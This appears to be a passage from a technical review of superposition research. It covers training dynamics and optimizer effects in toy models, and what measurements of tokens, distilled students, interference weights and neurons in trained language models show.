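The gap appears even with two equally important features in one dimension. Suppose p = 0.1 and the biases stay at zero. If the two starting weights have opposite signs, gradient descent usually reaches the antipodal pair, with a loss of 0.0033. If they have the same sign, it reaches McGrath's confused solution, with a loss of 0.031. Random starting weights have the same sign half the time, so about half of all runs end with about nine times the antipodal pair's loss.

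Trainable biases turn the confused solution into a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some direction. If one weight grows slightly while the other shrinks, the best bias for the stronger feature becomes slightly negative, and the ReLU prevents that bias from causing an error on empty inputs. Training can therefore leave the confused solution, though this may take a long time.

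Experimenters can hide such failures, or at least reduce them, by training many models and keeping the best. Several well-known figures rely on this:

| Result | Selection |
|---|---|
| Phase diagrams, 2022 | Ten models per point, the worst dropped, the rest averaged |
| Small models with a hidden ReLU, 2022 | 1,000 models per sparsity level, the one with the lowest loss shown |
| Pentagons with one feature rarer or more frequent, 2022 | Several fits per model, the one with the lowest loss kept |
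| Models trained on small datasets, 2023 | In some experiments several starts, the one with the lowest training loss kept |

The lowest loss among 1,000 runs is a good estimate of the optimum, but it doesn't show what a single run will produce. If one run in 200 reaches the best solution, 1,000 runs have a more than 99% chance of including it, while ten runs have only about a 5% chance. Elhage and colleagues report that typical solutions in the hidden-ReLU model were often similar to the best ones, so selecting the best run is less of a concern there. Averaging the best nine of ten runs removes an occasional failure, but common failures remain in the average and can blur a boundary that is sharp in theory.

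The random starting weights matter most in very narrow models. Elhage and colleagues found two hidden dimensions much harder to optimize than three, and Henighan and colleagues found that results depended much less on the starting weights above three dimensions. The run with 400 features and 30 dimensions is therefore probably less affected than the two-dimensional models whose pentagons illustrate most explanations of superposition. Longer training also seemed to produce cleaner shapes, so an irregular arrangement may mean that training stopped too early.

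### Polygons at which training pauses

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, calculated where training can pause in a standard model with two dimensions. Each input in their data has exactly one active feature, with a value uniform on [0,1]. They derived the loss exactly and proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, where the gradient is zero. The model drops features that aren't part of the polygon.

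For six features, their formula gives the following losses. A dropped feature can have either a negative bias, which makes its output always zero, or a bias of 1/12, its average value.

| Arrangement | Length | Bias | Loss, dropped features at zero | Loss, dropped features at their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square (two antipodal pairs), two dropped | 1 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| Pentagon, one dropped | 1.17 | −0.28 | 0.069 | 0.062 |
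| Hexagon | 1.32 | −0.62 | 0.048 | |

Of the square, pentagon and hexagon, the hexagon has the lowest loss, but the training runs did not reach it. Chen and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. They started some runs near a square so that the runs would pass through several critical points, and 400 others at weights sampled from a Bayesian model. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched the calculated values and dropped suddenly between them. Some runs went from a square to a pentagon, but they never observed a change from a pentagon to a hexagon.

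Their formula also shows why the model doesn't store the sixth feature. If the feature's bias is negative and its direction is short enough, its output is zero on every input and it doesn't disturb the other features. Small changes to its direction then have no effect on the loss, so there is no gradient to bring the feature back. If its bias is 1/12 instead, lengthening its direction slightly from zero lowers the loss by recovering some of its signal, but interference from the other five features raises the loss by about twice as much. The pentagon has to open up before the model can store the sixth feature, and no series of small changes that each lower the loss leads to that arrangement. This barrier is a property of the loss, so changing the optimizer would not remove it, though a different optimizer might avoid the pentagon earlier in training.

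Chen and colleagues compared training with Bayesian learning, which does not follow a path through the weights. It assigns each possible set of weights a probability based on n training examples and a prior. For large n, the most probable region is roughly the one with the lowest value of

nL + λ log n

where L is the region's loss and λ its learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. In simple cases λ is half the number of independent directions in which moving the weights changes the loss. It is 7 for the pentagon with a negative bias on the dropped feature and 8.5 for the hexagon, which has to fix two more weights and one more bias. Since the first term grows faster than the second, the pentagon is more probable for small datasets and the hexagon for large ones. The theory puts the switch at about 600 examples, and samples from the Bayesian model showed it between 600 and 700.

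The SGD runs had 1,000 training examples, more than enough to make the hexagon more probable under the Bayesian model, but they still stopped at the pentagon or earlier. Chen and colleagues conjecture that every transition in training has a Bayesian counterpart, but the hexagon shows that not every Bayesian transition has a counterpart in training. None of their runs began from ordinary random weights, so they don't show how often a typical run would end with five features instead of six.

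### Fixed shapes and stable shapes

Ivanov and colleagues studied the same problem for models of any width. They trained 3,200 models with 1,024 equally important and equally frequent features, using 32 widths from 16 to 512 dimensions, 50 levels of sparsity and two random seeds for each combination. In nearly all of them, the feature dimensionalities D_i added up to almost exactly the width m, with small gaps at high sparsity. Training therefore reliably uses all the dimensions, even if it doesn't find the best arrangement.

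To explain why such arrangements persist, they studied gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. Write M for the matrix WᵀW. Gradient flow changes M according to

dM/dt = −(MΦ + ΦM)

where Φ is a symmetric matrix that depends on the model's average errors. If Φ maps each eigenspace of M to itself, these eigenspaces stop moving, and features no longer shift from one group to another. Ivanov and colleagues show that this holds for evenly spread, highly symmetric arrangements, such as regular polygons, when all features are equally sparse. The lengths of the directions can still change.

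This result shows that training would stay at a perfectly symmetric arrangement, but not that it would return there after a small disturbance. For example, the confused pair meets the condition because its two features are interchangeable and fill their one dimension evenly. Yet with trainable biases, a small disturbance lowers the loss, and training then moves the model away from that arrangement. Ivanov and colleagues hypothesize that the trained shapes are stable. Many runs end near full use of the dimensions, which supports the hypothesis, but a proof would have to show that the loss rises in every direction around a given shape, apart from rotations.

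### Sudden drops in the loss

In one of the 2022 runs, all features ended up in antipodal pairs, but some first jumped between different dimensionalities and swapped places. The loss fell slightly at the first jump and more at the second. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many such jumps, each too small to see. Another model, with three dimensions and two sets of three correlated features, first learned a linear solution like principal component analysis. Its feature vectors then passed through several distinct shapes before forming an octahedron, and the route varied between runs.

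The jumps might be McGrath's hops between minima, which would require noise or large steps because small exact steps never lead uphill. Alternatively, a model might slow down near a saddle point, where the gradient is nearly zero, and speed up again as it moves away, which requires no noise. Chen and colleagues trained on batches of 20 examples, so their runs were noisy enough for either explanation. Repeating the runs with the exact loss, for which they have a formula, would remove the noise and show which jumps remain.

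The time a model spends near a saddle point depends on the optimizer. Take a feature that has an empty dimension available, no bias and a starting weight w of 0.001. Under gradient flow, the weight grows at the rate

dw/dt = (4p/3) w (1 − w²)

which is very slow at first because w is small. It takes a time of about 4.8/p to reach 0.5, so a feature that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long. Adam's rescaling of the gradient cancels the factor p. At a learning rate of 0.001 and with exact gradients, it needs a few hundred steps for the common feature and the rare one alike. With gradient descent, features of very different frequencies would therefore appear one after another, each with its own drop in the loss, while Adam would learn them at nearly the same time.

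A similar contrast appears with Muon, a recent optimizer that adjusts each update of a weight matrix so that all its nonzero singular values are about equal. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) describe how gradient descent on two-layer linear networks learns the principal components one by one, from strongest to weakest, and has to escape a saddle point before each. A simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same speed and avoids these saddle points. They observed similar behavior in an image classifier trained on handwritten digits, where each image also had a bright pixel whose position indicated the correct label. The network trained with Muon began using the pixel early, while the one trained with SGD relied on the digit alone for much longer.

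Jumps caused by differences in importance or frequency would therefore probably be weaker under Adam or Muon. But in the 2022 model, all the features were equally important and equally sparse, so there was no natural order in which to learn them. Its jumps seem to come from features shifting position relative to one another. The runs by Chen and colleagues show that this also happens under plain SGD, so it isn't a side effect of adaptive optimizers.

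### Starting biases and the learning rate

Adam Jermyn, Nicholas Schiefer and Evan Hubinger showed in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* that a model can learn very different solutions with the same loss, depending on its training settings. Their model receives 512 sparse features, of which eight are active on average, after a fixed random matrix has compressed them into 64 dimensions. It has to recover the features using a layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons and a linear output layer. The researchers call a neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounts for more than 99.9% of its total response when they activate the features one at a time.

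Models trained with different learning rates reached indistinguishable losses, but higher rates produced far more monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had neurons that came close to the threshold for monosemanticity. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the polysemantic ones had small positive biases.

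Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger used this pattern to control the outcome. They lowered the starting biases by 1, so that no neuron was active at first. Inactive neurons receive no gradient, so the researchers added a little weight decay on the biases, which slowly moved them back towards zero until the neurons became active. They switched the decay off for the second half of training, so the final model minimized the plain reconstruction loss. Every learning rate they tried with this procedure produced a highly monosemantic model.

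They weakly believe that the two kinds of solution lie in separate basins of the loss. If a path of equal loss connected the two, the number of monosemantic neurons should have kept drifting after the loss levelled off. It mostly did not when features were equally frequent. When frequencies followed a power law, the number kept rising, which they attribute to rare features that the model learns late and that barely affect the loss.

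The method was less reliable on a harder task, in which the model had to return the absolute values of the features. On this task, more monosemantic models had lower losses, and a negative starting bias was enough to produce them only with a high learning rate or weak weight decay.

These results concern polysemantic neurons more than superposition. In every model, the input compresses 512 features into 64 dimensions and the hidden layer has two neurons per feature, so the training settings determine how the model unpacks features that are already in superposition. The results also mean that the number of polysemantic neurons in a trained network is weak evidence of how many the task requires. Learning rates and starting biases could also affect which polygon a run reaches in the standard toy model, but this experiment did not test that.

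### Adam and the hidden axes

Gradient descent preserves the rotation symmetry of the standard toy model's hidden space. If O is a rotation, the gradient at OW is O times the gradient at W, so a run that starts from rotated weights stays a rotated copy of the original run, apart from rounding errors.

Adam's step depends on how the model's hidden space is oriented, because Adam rescales each entry of the gradient separately. On the first step, each weight moves by the learning rate η, in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient. Suppose the downhill direction for one feature in a two-dimensional layer is (1, 0.1), about 6 degrees from the first axis. Adam moves the weights by (η, η), which is 45 degrees from that axis. If we first rotate the hidden space so that the downhill direction lies on an axis, Adam moves along that axis.

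*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) sorts optimizers by this property for models whose loss depends only on the product of two weight matrices. The rotation-equivariant optimizers are gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and "scalar-Adam", an Adam variant with one shared scale for all weights. Adam, RMSProp, Lion, Adafactor and methods that use only the sign of each gradient entry are not rotation-equivariant. The same reasoning applies to the tied toy model, whose loss depends only on WᵀW and the biases.

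Singh tested nine optimizers on recovering a 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3 from too few measurements to determine it, so many solutions fit equally well. At their best learning rates, the four rotation-equivariant optimizers had recovery errors of at most 0.313 in every run, and the other five had errors of at least 0.337. Gradually replacing Adam's separate scale for each parameter with a shared one reduced its error from 0.57 to 0.20, so most of its disadvantage came from the separate scales, not from momentum or adapting the step size.

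The effect on the toy model's stored features is probably smaller. In Singh's problem, countless matrices fit the data perfectly, and the optimizer alone determines which one training finds. The toy model can't reconstruct its inputs perfectly, so the loss rules out most arrangements. The optimizer can still affect which of several separate minima training reaches, such as the pentagon or the hexagon. It can also affect which arrangement training finds when several have nearly equal losses, as is common in large models.

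The optimizer can certainly affect how features line up with the hidden axes. If the starting weights are independent normal random numbers, every orientation is equally likely at the start and remains equally likely after training with gradient descent. Any systematic preference for the axes in such a model must therefore come from the optimizer. This conclusion is less certain if the starting weights are uniformly distributed, because the possible weights form a cube, which already has preferred directions.

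*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found a preference for particular coordinate axes in a much larger network, a transformer with 200 million parameters, even though the architecture gave no reason for one. A few coordinates of the residual stream, the list of activations that the transformer's layers read from and write to, had extremely large values. The kurtosis of the activations should be 3 if the axes have no special role. It was far higher, but after a random rotation of the activations it was almost exactly 3.

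They then ruled out other explanations. The effect remained when they replaced the normalization step with one that treats all directions equally. Rotating the trained model barely changed its loss, which suggests that limited numerical precision was not the cause. They also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers that compute with it. It performed equally well, but the large values appeared along the layers' axes instead of the residual stream's. By elimination, they tentatively attributed the effect to Adam. The blog post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* describes a more direct test: rotate a network's parameters, train it and undo the rotation. SGD produces the same network as training without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one.

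An optimizer that favours the axes could still spread each feature across several neurons. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small ReLU classifiers on clusters of points in a plane. Under gradient descent, all neurons aligned with a single line, which made the decision boundary straight. Under Adam, many neurons settled on the two diagonals, and the boundary was bent and more accurate. The axes here are those of the input, and DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, found that even a small rotation of the data can make Adam lose this advantage. If Adam treats hidden axes similarly, it could draw a toy model's features towards diagonals, where every feature involves every neuron.

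### A comparison that would settle the matter

None of these studies compares optimizers in the standard toy model. Superposition has appeared under plain gradient descent, SGD, Adam and AdamW, so it doesn't depend on any one of them. But those experiments also differed in their data, size and weight decay, so they can't show whether the optimizer changes the amount or shape of superposition.

A direct test of the optimizer's effect would train the same model with gradient descent, Adam, scalar-Adam and Muon, using the same starting weights and sequence of inputs, without weight decay. Six features in two dimensions would be a good first case because the losses of the pentagon and the hexagon are known. Comparing the share of runs that store all six features, over several hundred normally distributed starts per optimizer, would show whether the optimizer affects the amount of superposition.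 Training the model with 400 features and 30 dimensions using each optimizer would show whether the plateau at half a dimension per feature depends on the optimizer.

Measuring the effect of the axes would also require a rotated copy of each start and a copy with a tiny random change. Singh used this control on attention heads. At the first step, Adam separated rotated copies by about 10,000 times as much as copies that differed by one part in ten million. In the toy model, the final matrices WᵀW could be compared in the same way within each set of copies. If they match under Adam, the optimizer affects only the orientation of the features. If they differ, rotation can send an individual run to a different arrangement, although it can't change how often Adam reaches each arrangement across many random starts. Including scalar-Adam would separate the effect of adaptive step sizes from that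 of the axes.

### Too few examples

Most toy experiments generate new inputs at every step, so the model never sees the same one twice. Henighan and colleagues trained the standard model on fixed datasets. Their inputs had 10,000 features, about ten of them active at a time, and the model had two dimensions. They used AdamW for 50,000 steps and computed every gradient from the whole dataset, which seemed important for clear results.

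With small datasets, the feature directions W_i are disordered, while the hidden vectors of the T training examples form the regular polygon mentioned in the section on tied weights. Applying the formula for D_i to examples instead of features gives each example 2/T, an equal share of the two dimensions. The model has stored the examples in superposition, and someone who examined only the feature directions would miss the pattern. With large datasets, the model stores five features as a pentagon and largely ignores the other 9,995. Between these extremes, neither pattern is clear, and the error on new inputs rises and then falls as the dataset grows.

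In a comment published with the paper, Jermyn investigated how large the dataset must be before the model starts to learn features. Changing the firing probability changed this size, but changing the weight decay did not. Models with two dimensions began to store features once each feature occurred about ten times in the dataset. At a firing probability of 0.001, though, the original models needed 5,000 examples (about five occurrences per feature) and Jermyn's needed 20,000 (about 20), and neither side could explain the difference. The rule was less precise in wider models.

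In large datasets, repeated examples can also displace features. When one example appeared five times among 30,000, the model stored it in place of one of the five features. When more than five examples were repeated, the model stored five of them and none of the features. Training time also matters, since some models trained on datasets of intermediate size learned features but lost them by the end of training.

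Using new inputs at every step prevents memorization, but it doesn't guarantee that every feature appears often enough for the model to learn it. In the weight decay experiments by Liu and colleagues, the smaller models were trained on about 41 million inputs. At the most uneven frequencies tested, the rarest of the 1,000 features would appear in only about 25 of those inputs. Such a feature may have a negligible direction because storing it would not lower the loss, or because training ended before the model had learned it. Training longer would distinguish the two cases.

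## What holds in trained language models

A transformer language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. It turns each token into a vector in the residual stream, and dozens of layers then read this vector and add their outputs to it. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which consist of neurons with an activation function, process each position separately. After the last layer, an output matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

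Hardly any design choice of the standard toy model survives in such a network:

| Standard toy model | Language model | Toy results most in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The decoder is the transpose of the encoder | Different weights write and read most features | The limit of 2m features, the plateau at half a dimension |
| Squared error on every output | Cross-entropy on the next token | Which features the model drops |
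| Independent features | Words and concepts that occur together | Separate small polytopes |
| One linear map into the hidden layer | Many layers add to one residual stream | A single fixed arrangement of directions |
| The experimenter knows every feature | Nobody has a complete list | Any count of stored features |

Some language models, including GPT-2, use the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them. This differs from the tying in the toy model because these models receive one token and have to predict another, with all their layers in between.

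The biggest obstacle to testing the toy model's predictions in a trained language model is probably that no one has a list of the language model's features. Researchers can use features they can name, such as tokens, or estimate features with a sparse autoencoder. These estimates depend on the autoencoder's size and sparsity penalty, and a good score doesn't guarantee that they are right. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which some autoencoders' directions barely moved from their random starting values, yet these autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

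### Tokens as features

Liu and colleagues avoided autoencoders by treating each token as a feature. The number of features n is then the vocabulary size, often more than 50,000, and a token's direction is its row in the output matrix. They examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They concluded from the lengths and overlaps of the rows that all four families are in strong superposition. After they scaled the rows to length 1, the mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, as in the toy model.

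They also fitted the models' losses with

L = C/m^a + L₀

where the constant L₀ covers everything that doesn't depend on size, such as the unpredictability of language, and may differ between datasets and model families. The exponent a came out at 0.91 ± 0.04. From the published scaling law of the Chinchilla models they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06. The toy model gives an exponent of about 1 under strong superposition. Liu and colleagues argue that the change of loss function should not affect this, because for small overlaps the cross-entropy also grows roughly in proportion to the mean squared overlap.

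The match in the overlaps is weak evidence, because random directions would produce it too. The squared overlap of two random unit vectors in m dimensions averages exactly 1/m. For the smallest GPT-2, with 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, that is 0.00130, while the lowest possible average is 0.00128. An untrained output matrix of random numbers would therefore be within 2% of the minimum.

Borobia and colleagues make this objection in general and support it with measurements on trained models. They compared the interference in 24 published autoencoder dictionaries and 16 MLP weight matrices with the lowest possible under a linear readout at full strength. Random matrices of the same shapes exceeded this minimum by at most 0.05%, while the trained matrices all did worse, exceeding it by 0.6% to 20%. Autoencoders trained the same way on a randomly initialized copy of a language model stayed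 within 0.7% of the minimum, which suggests that the excess comes from what the language model learned and not from fitting an autoencoder.

Interference above the minimum measures how unevenly a model divides its dimensions among features. Under the best linear readout, each feature has a share of the dimensions, called its leverage, and the shares add up to the number of dimensions. Interference is lowest when all shares are equal, whether or not the feature directions mean anything. Trained models apparently divide their dimensions unevenly. Toy models also do this when some features are more frequent than others, but the measurements don't show that frequency is the cause in trained models.

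The loss exponent is better evidence than the overlaps, because weak superposition predicts that loss falls more slowly with width. Token frequencies follow a power law with an exponent close to 1. If a model of width m stored only the m most frequent of 50,000 tokens, doubling the width from 1,024 to 2,048 would lower the loss from dropped tokens by only about 18%. With a loss exponent of 0.91, doubling the width lowers the part of the loss that depends on size by 47%.

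However, the larger models in these families are also deeper. Their parameter counts grow roughly as m^2.52, where m is the width, so a model with twice the width has nearly six times as many parameters. Any theory that explains how the loss falls with total size would therefore also give an exponent for width. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that limited depth must account for part of the loss. They assume that the parts due to width and depth are about equal and fall at the same rate, which would leave the exponent near 1, but they did not measure the two parts separately.

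### Superposition despite weight decay

In the toy model, positive weight decay weakened superposition. Language models are usually trained with positive weight decay, yet they appear to be in strong superposition. Liu and colleagues did not investigate why, but offer two guesses.

Their first guess is that the softmax penalizes giving a token no direction. In the toy model, a feature with a zero direction and zero bias outputs zero, which is correct whenever the feature is absent. In a language model, a token with a zero row scores zero in every context and takes probability away from the correct token. If 50,000 wrong tokens all score zero, the correct one needs a score of 10.8 to reach a probability of one half. If the wrong tokens score −2, it needs only 8.8. Giving even unimportant tokens a nonzero row that overlaps negatively with the hidden vectors of other tokens' contexts therefore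 lowers the loss.

Gradient descent also lengthens the row of a token that never occurs in training, although the model learns nothing about when to predict that token. Each step moves the row away from the hidden vectors that gave the token a high probability. Several such tokens could easily end up with long rows pointing in much the same direction, and no decoder could then tell them apart. Row length is therefore weaker evidence of what is stored in a language model than in the toy model.

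The second guess, that language models have enough room for nearly orthogonal directions because m²/2 is larger than the vocabulary, can't be the whole explanation. In the toy models with 10,240 features, m²/2 is larger than the number of features at any width m above 143, but with a decay of 0.1 these models were the examples of weak superposition at widths up to 1,024.

The same decay setting may also be much weaker in a language model. Under AdamW, the total shrinkage depends on the decay multiplied by the sum of the learning rates over all training steps. In the smaller toy models that sum was about 100, so a decay of 0.1 acting alone would shrink a weight by a factor of about 22,000. A language model trained for 100,000 steps at an average learning rate of 0.0002 has a sum of 20, and the same decay would shrink a weight by a factor of only about 7. Training could end before decay removes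 many features. Training small language models with several decay strengths and measuring their output matrices would test this explanation. Repeating the toy model's weight decay sweep with a softmax output and a cross-entropy loss would test the first guess.

### A critical width in distilled models

Knowledge distillation trains a small "student" model to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, propose that a student of width m can keep at most

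m / (p log(1/p))

of the teacher's features, where p is the average firing probability, and that it drops the least important ones. Guo and colleagues derived the same expression for the number of features that a narrow toy model stores. On standard toy models with up to 40 features, the predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.93.

Sarkar and Deka then applied the formula to Pythia-410M, a language model with a width of 1,024. They estimated its features with sparse autoencoders of 32,768 units. In layer 12, 28,665 units were in use, with 218 active at a time on average. The formula gives a critical width of 1,065 for storing them all, just above the model's actual width.

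That number depends heavily on the autoencoder. For n features with E active on average, the critical width is E log(n/E). Doubling the number of features would raise it only to about 1,220, while doubling the number of active ones would raise it to about 1,830. The strength of the autoencoder's sparsity penalty largely controls how many are active. For layer 8, the paper gives the average number of active units as 235 in one place and about 7,400 in another, which lead to critical widths of 1,147 and more than 10,000.

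The main experiment trained five students with the same depth and vocabulary as the teacher. The loss here is how far the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's, in nats per token:

| Student width | Features kept, by the formula | Predicted loss from dropped features, relative to width 128 | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,446 | 1 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 6,892 | 0.503 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 13,784 | 0.140 | 0.733 |
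| 768 | 20,676 | 0.020 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 27,568 | 0.001 | 0.586 |

Sarkar and Deka describe the measured loss as a multiple of the predicted loss plus a constant baseline, which fits the five points well (R² = 0.993). A smooth power law with an exponent of 0.47 fits slightly better (R² = 0.998) but has one more free parameter. All the students are narrower than the critical width, so the experiment can't show whether anything changes at that width.

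The paper attributes the baseline to the architecture, but a student with the teacher's width, depth and vocabulary should be able to copy the teacher exactly. The student's loss of 0.586 more likely reflects short training, on about 490 million tokens. If narrower students were undertrained to a different degree, a constant baseline would not separate the effect of width from that of training.

The students fill a gap in the measurements by Liu and colleagues because they differ from each other in width but not in depth. Their exponent is 0.47, about half the 0.91 that Liu and colleagues found. The comparison is rough, since the losses differ and the fitted exponent depends heavily on the constant fitted with it, but it gives some reason to doubt that width alone produces an exponent near 1.

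### Interference between real tokens

The toy model also predicts that storing features along overlapping directions creates unwanted connections between them. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these interference weights. In the toy model, they are the off-diagonal entries of WᵀW, while the diagonal entries are the useful weights that copy each feature.

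Olah and colleagues compared a toy model of 100 features in 20 dimensions with a one-layer transformer that Anthropic had studied in 2023. The transformer weights they examined connect features found by an autoencoder to the tokens those features make more or less likely. Histograms of the weights look alike in the two models. So do plots of the weights from two training runs with different random seeds. In each model, the useful weights are large in both runs, while the interference weights of one run are unrelated to those of the other. Olah and colleagues made the comparison by eye and ask readers to treat it as preliminary.

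Useful and interference weights differ clearly in size in the standard toy model but overlap in the transformer, for instance for a feature that responds to base64 text (binary data written as letters and digits). A researcher therefore can't remove the transformer's interference by deleting small weights. Olah and colleagues reproduced the overlap by changing the toy model's task from copying to a random sparse mixture of 128 features, using 16 dimensions and separate encoder and decoder weights. The clean separation in the standard model is thus an artifact of copying, where every useful weight has the same ideal value. The new model matched the transformer only if they stopped training before it converged.

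In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found interference weights without an autoencoder. They trained a one-layer transformer with a width of 256 and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Multiplying its input and output matrices gives the direct weight from each token to each possible next token. This product corresponds to VᵀW in an untied toy model, and its features are known because they are tokens.

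The largest direct weight from the token "IN" favors "utions" as the next token, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Any effect this weight has on the output therefore increases the loss. It changes the output probabilities about a thousand times less than the most influential weights from the same token, because other paths through the network outweigh it. The competing paths and the softmax suppress interference here much as the ReLU and the bias do in the toy model.

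The product matrices, including those that involve the MLP and attention layers, contain about 331 million weights, compared with 2.9 million parameters in the original model. Removing the 70% of these weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. But helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, and nearly half of a random sample helped on average. Turner and colleagues trained this transformer without weight decay, so the result doesn't explain how superposition survives decay. It is still the clearest evidence that the kind of interference seen in the toy model occurs in a trained language model.

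### Neurons with one main job

Superposition became popular as an explanation of polysemantic neurons, but several studies from 2026 suggest that neurons are less polysemantic than researchers had believed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. The broadest challenge is Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire.

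Cammarata helped find an early example of apparent superposition in InceptionV1, an image classifier. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and the researchers assumed that later neurons recovered it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons. If so, the example never met the recovery requirement for superposition. A famous neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars also turned out to detect V-shaped outlines.

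Retraining the classifier at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated features. This contradicts the toy model with independent features, where unrelated features share space when it runs short. It is closer to the toy model with correlated features, where a shortage of space causes those features to merge. The toy model also has a separate target for each feature, so merging two kinds of car would always increase its error, whereas treating them alike may barely increase a classifier's error.

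Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7% have two related ones. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI judged only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. *I Can See Everything* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the two figures aren't directly comparable. *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Cammarata's new estimate for GPT-2 XL itself is about 70%, based on a sample of 500 neurons. Better tools and looser criteria must therefore account for much of the increase.

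Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*). Cammarata calls the language-model figures preliminary and notes that they depend on how many weak activations one counts. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

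Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons write instead of what activates them. Whenever an MLP neuron is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. That contribution contained two unrelated concepts in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looks polysemantic from its inputs because it activates for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, but it adds the name "John" in both cases.

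This conflicts with the shared codes that toy models learn when they compute more functions than they have neurons. In the network trained with the fourth-power loss, each neuron served 10 to 12 unrelated features and contributed to all of their outputs whenever it was active. Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, whereas the toy network's groups of neurons had no such relation, so the need to change many neurons doesn't by itself show the same kind of shared code.

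The neuron studies have much less bearing on superposition in the residual stream. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 MLP neurons, which all write to a stream of 1,600 dimensions. Even if every neuron represented exactly one concept, there would be 192 output vectors per dimension, so most of them would have to overlap with many others. Many neurons may write the same concept, so the number of distinct features is smaller, but it could still be far larger than 1,600. Single-concept neurons also don't affect the results on tokens, because the output matrix still has to score tens of thousands of tokens from a few thousand dimensions.

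### Polytopes, antipodal pairs and sudden transitions

The measurements above can't settle whether language models contain the toy model's shapes. The average squared overlap, for example, could be almost the same with or without them. If every token in the smallest GPT-2 had an exact opposite and its other overlaps were random, each token would have one squared overlap of 1 among about 50,000, which would raise the average by only 1.5%.

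Each token's lowest cosine with any other token would be much more informative. If the 50,257 token directions were random in 768 dimensions, this would be about −0.15, whereas a token with an antipodal partner would have a value of −1. This check needs only the output matrix, though a direction shared by many rare tokens would have to be removed first.

The neuron studies could also miss antipodal pairs because, in many recent models, an MLP neuron can have negative activations. A negative activation adds the neuron's fixed output vector with the opposite sign, so if a neuron's positive and negative activations represent two unrelated features, those features form an antipodal pair. Cammarata's estimate counts the two signs separately, so it would treat such a neuron as two units with one feature each. The share of neurons whose positive and negative activations represent unrelated features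 would directly measure how common this arrangement is.

The evidence here for or against polygons in language models is indirect. Olah and colleagues trained a toy model with equally important features to convergence and could see the pentagon's angles, 72 and 144 degrees, in its weights when the firing probability was 0.25. At 0.001, the overlaps had an upper limit but no clean shape. The histograms that resembled those of the real transformer came from a model they had deliberately undertrained. Clusters and circles also appear when a toy model learns from real text. Together, these results make separate regular polygons unlikely in language models but don't rule them out.

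There is also no good evidence of sudden transitions. The distilled students' loss fell smoothly as width increased, and classifiers trained on the hidden layer of the width-128 student could still detect all six broad properties that Sarkar and Deka tested, such as whether a text was French or legal. Accuracy on each property differed from the teacher's by an average of 1.3 percentage points, although the formula implies that this student had dropped 88% of the features. The smooth total loss could still be made up of thousands of small jumps, one for each dropped feature. Sarkar and Deka expect these jumps but leave it to future work to test for them by tracking individual features as the student gets narrower.
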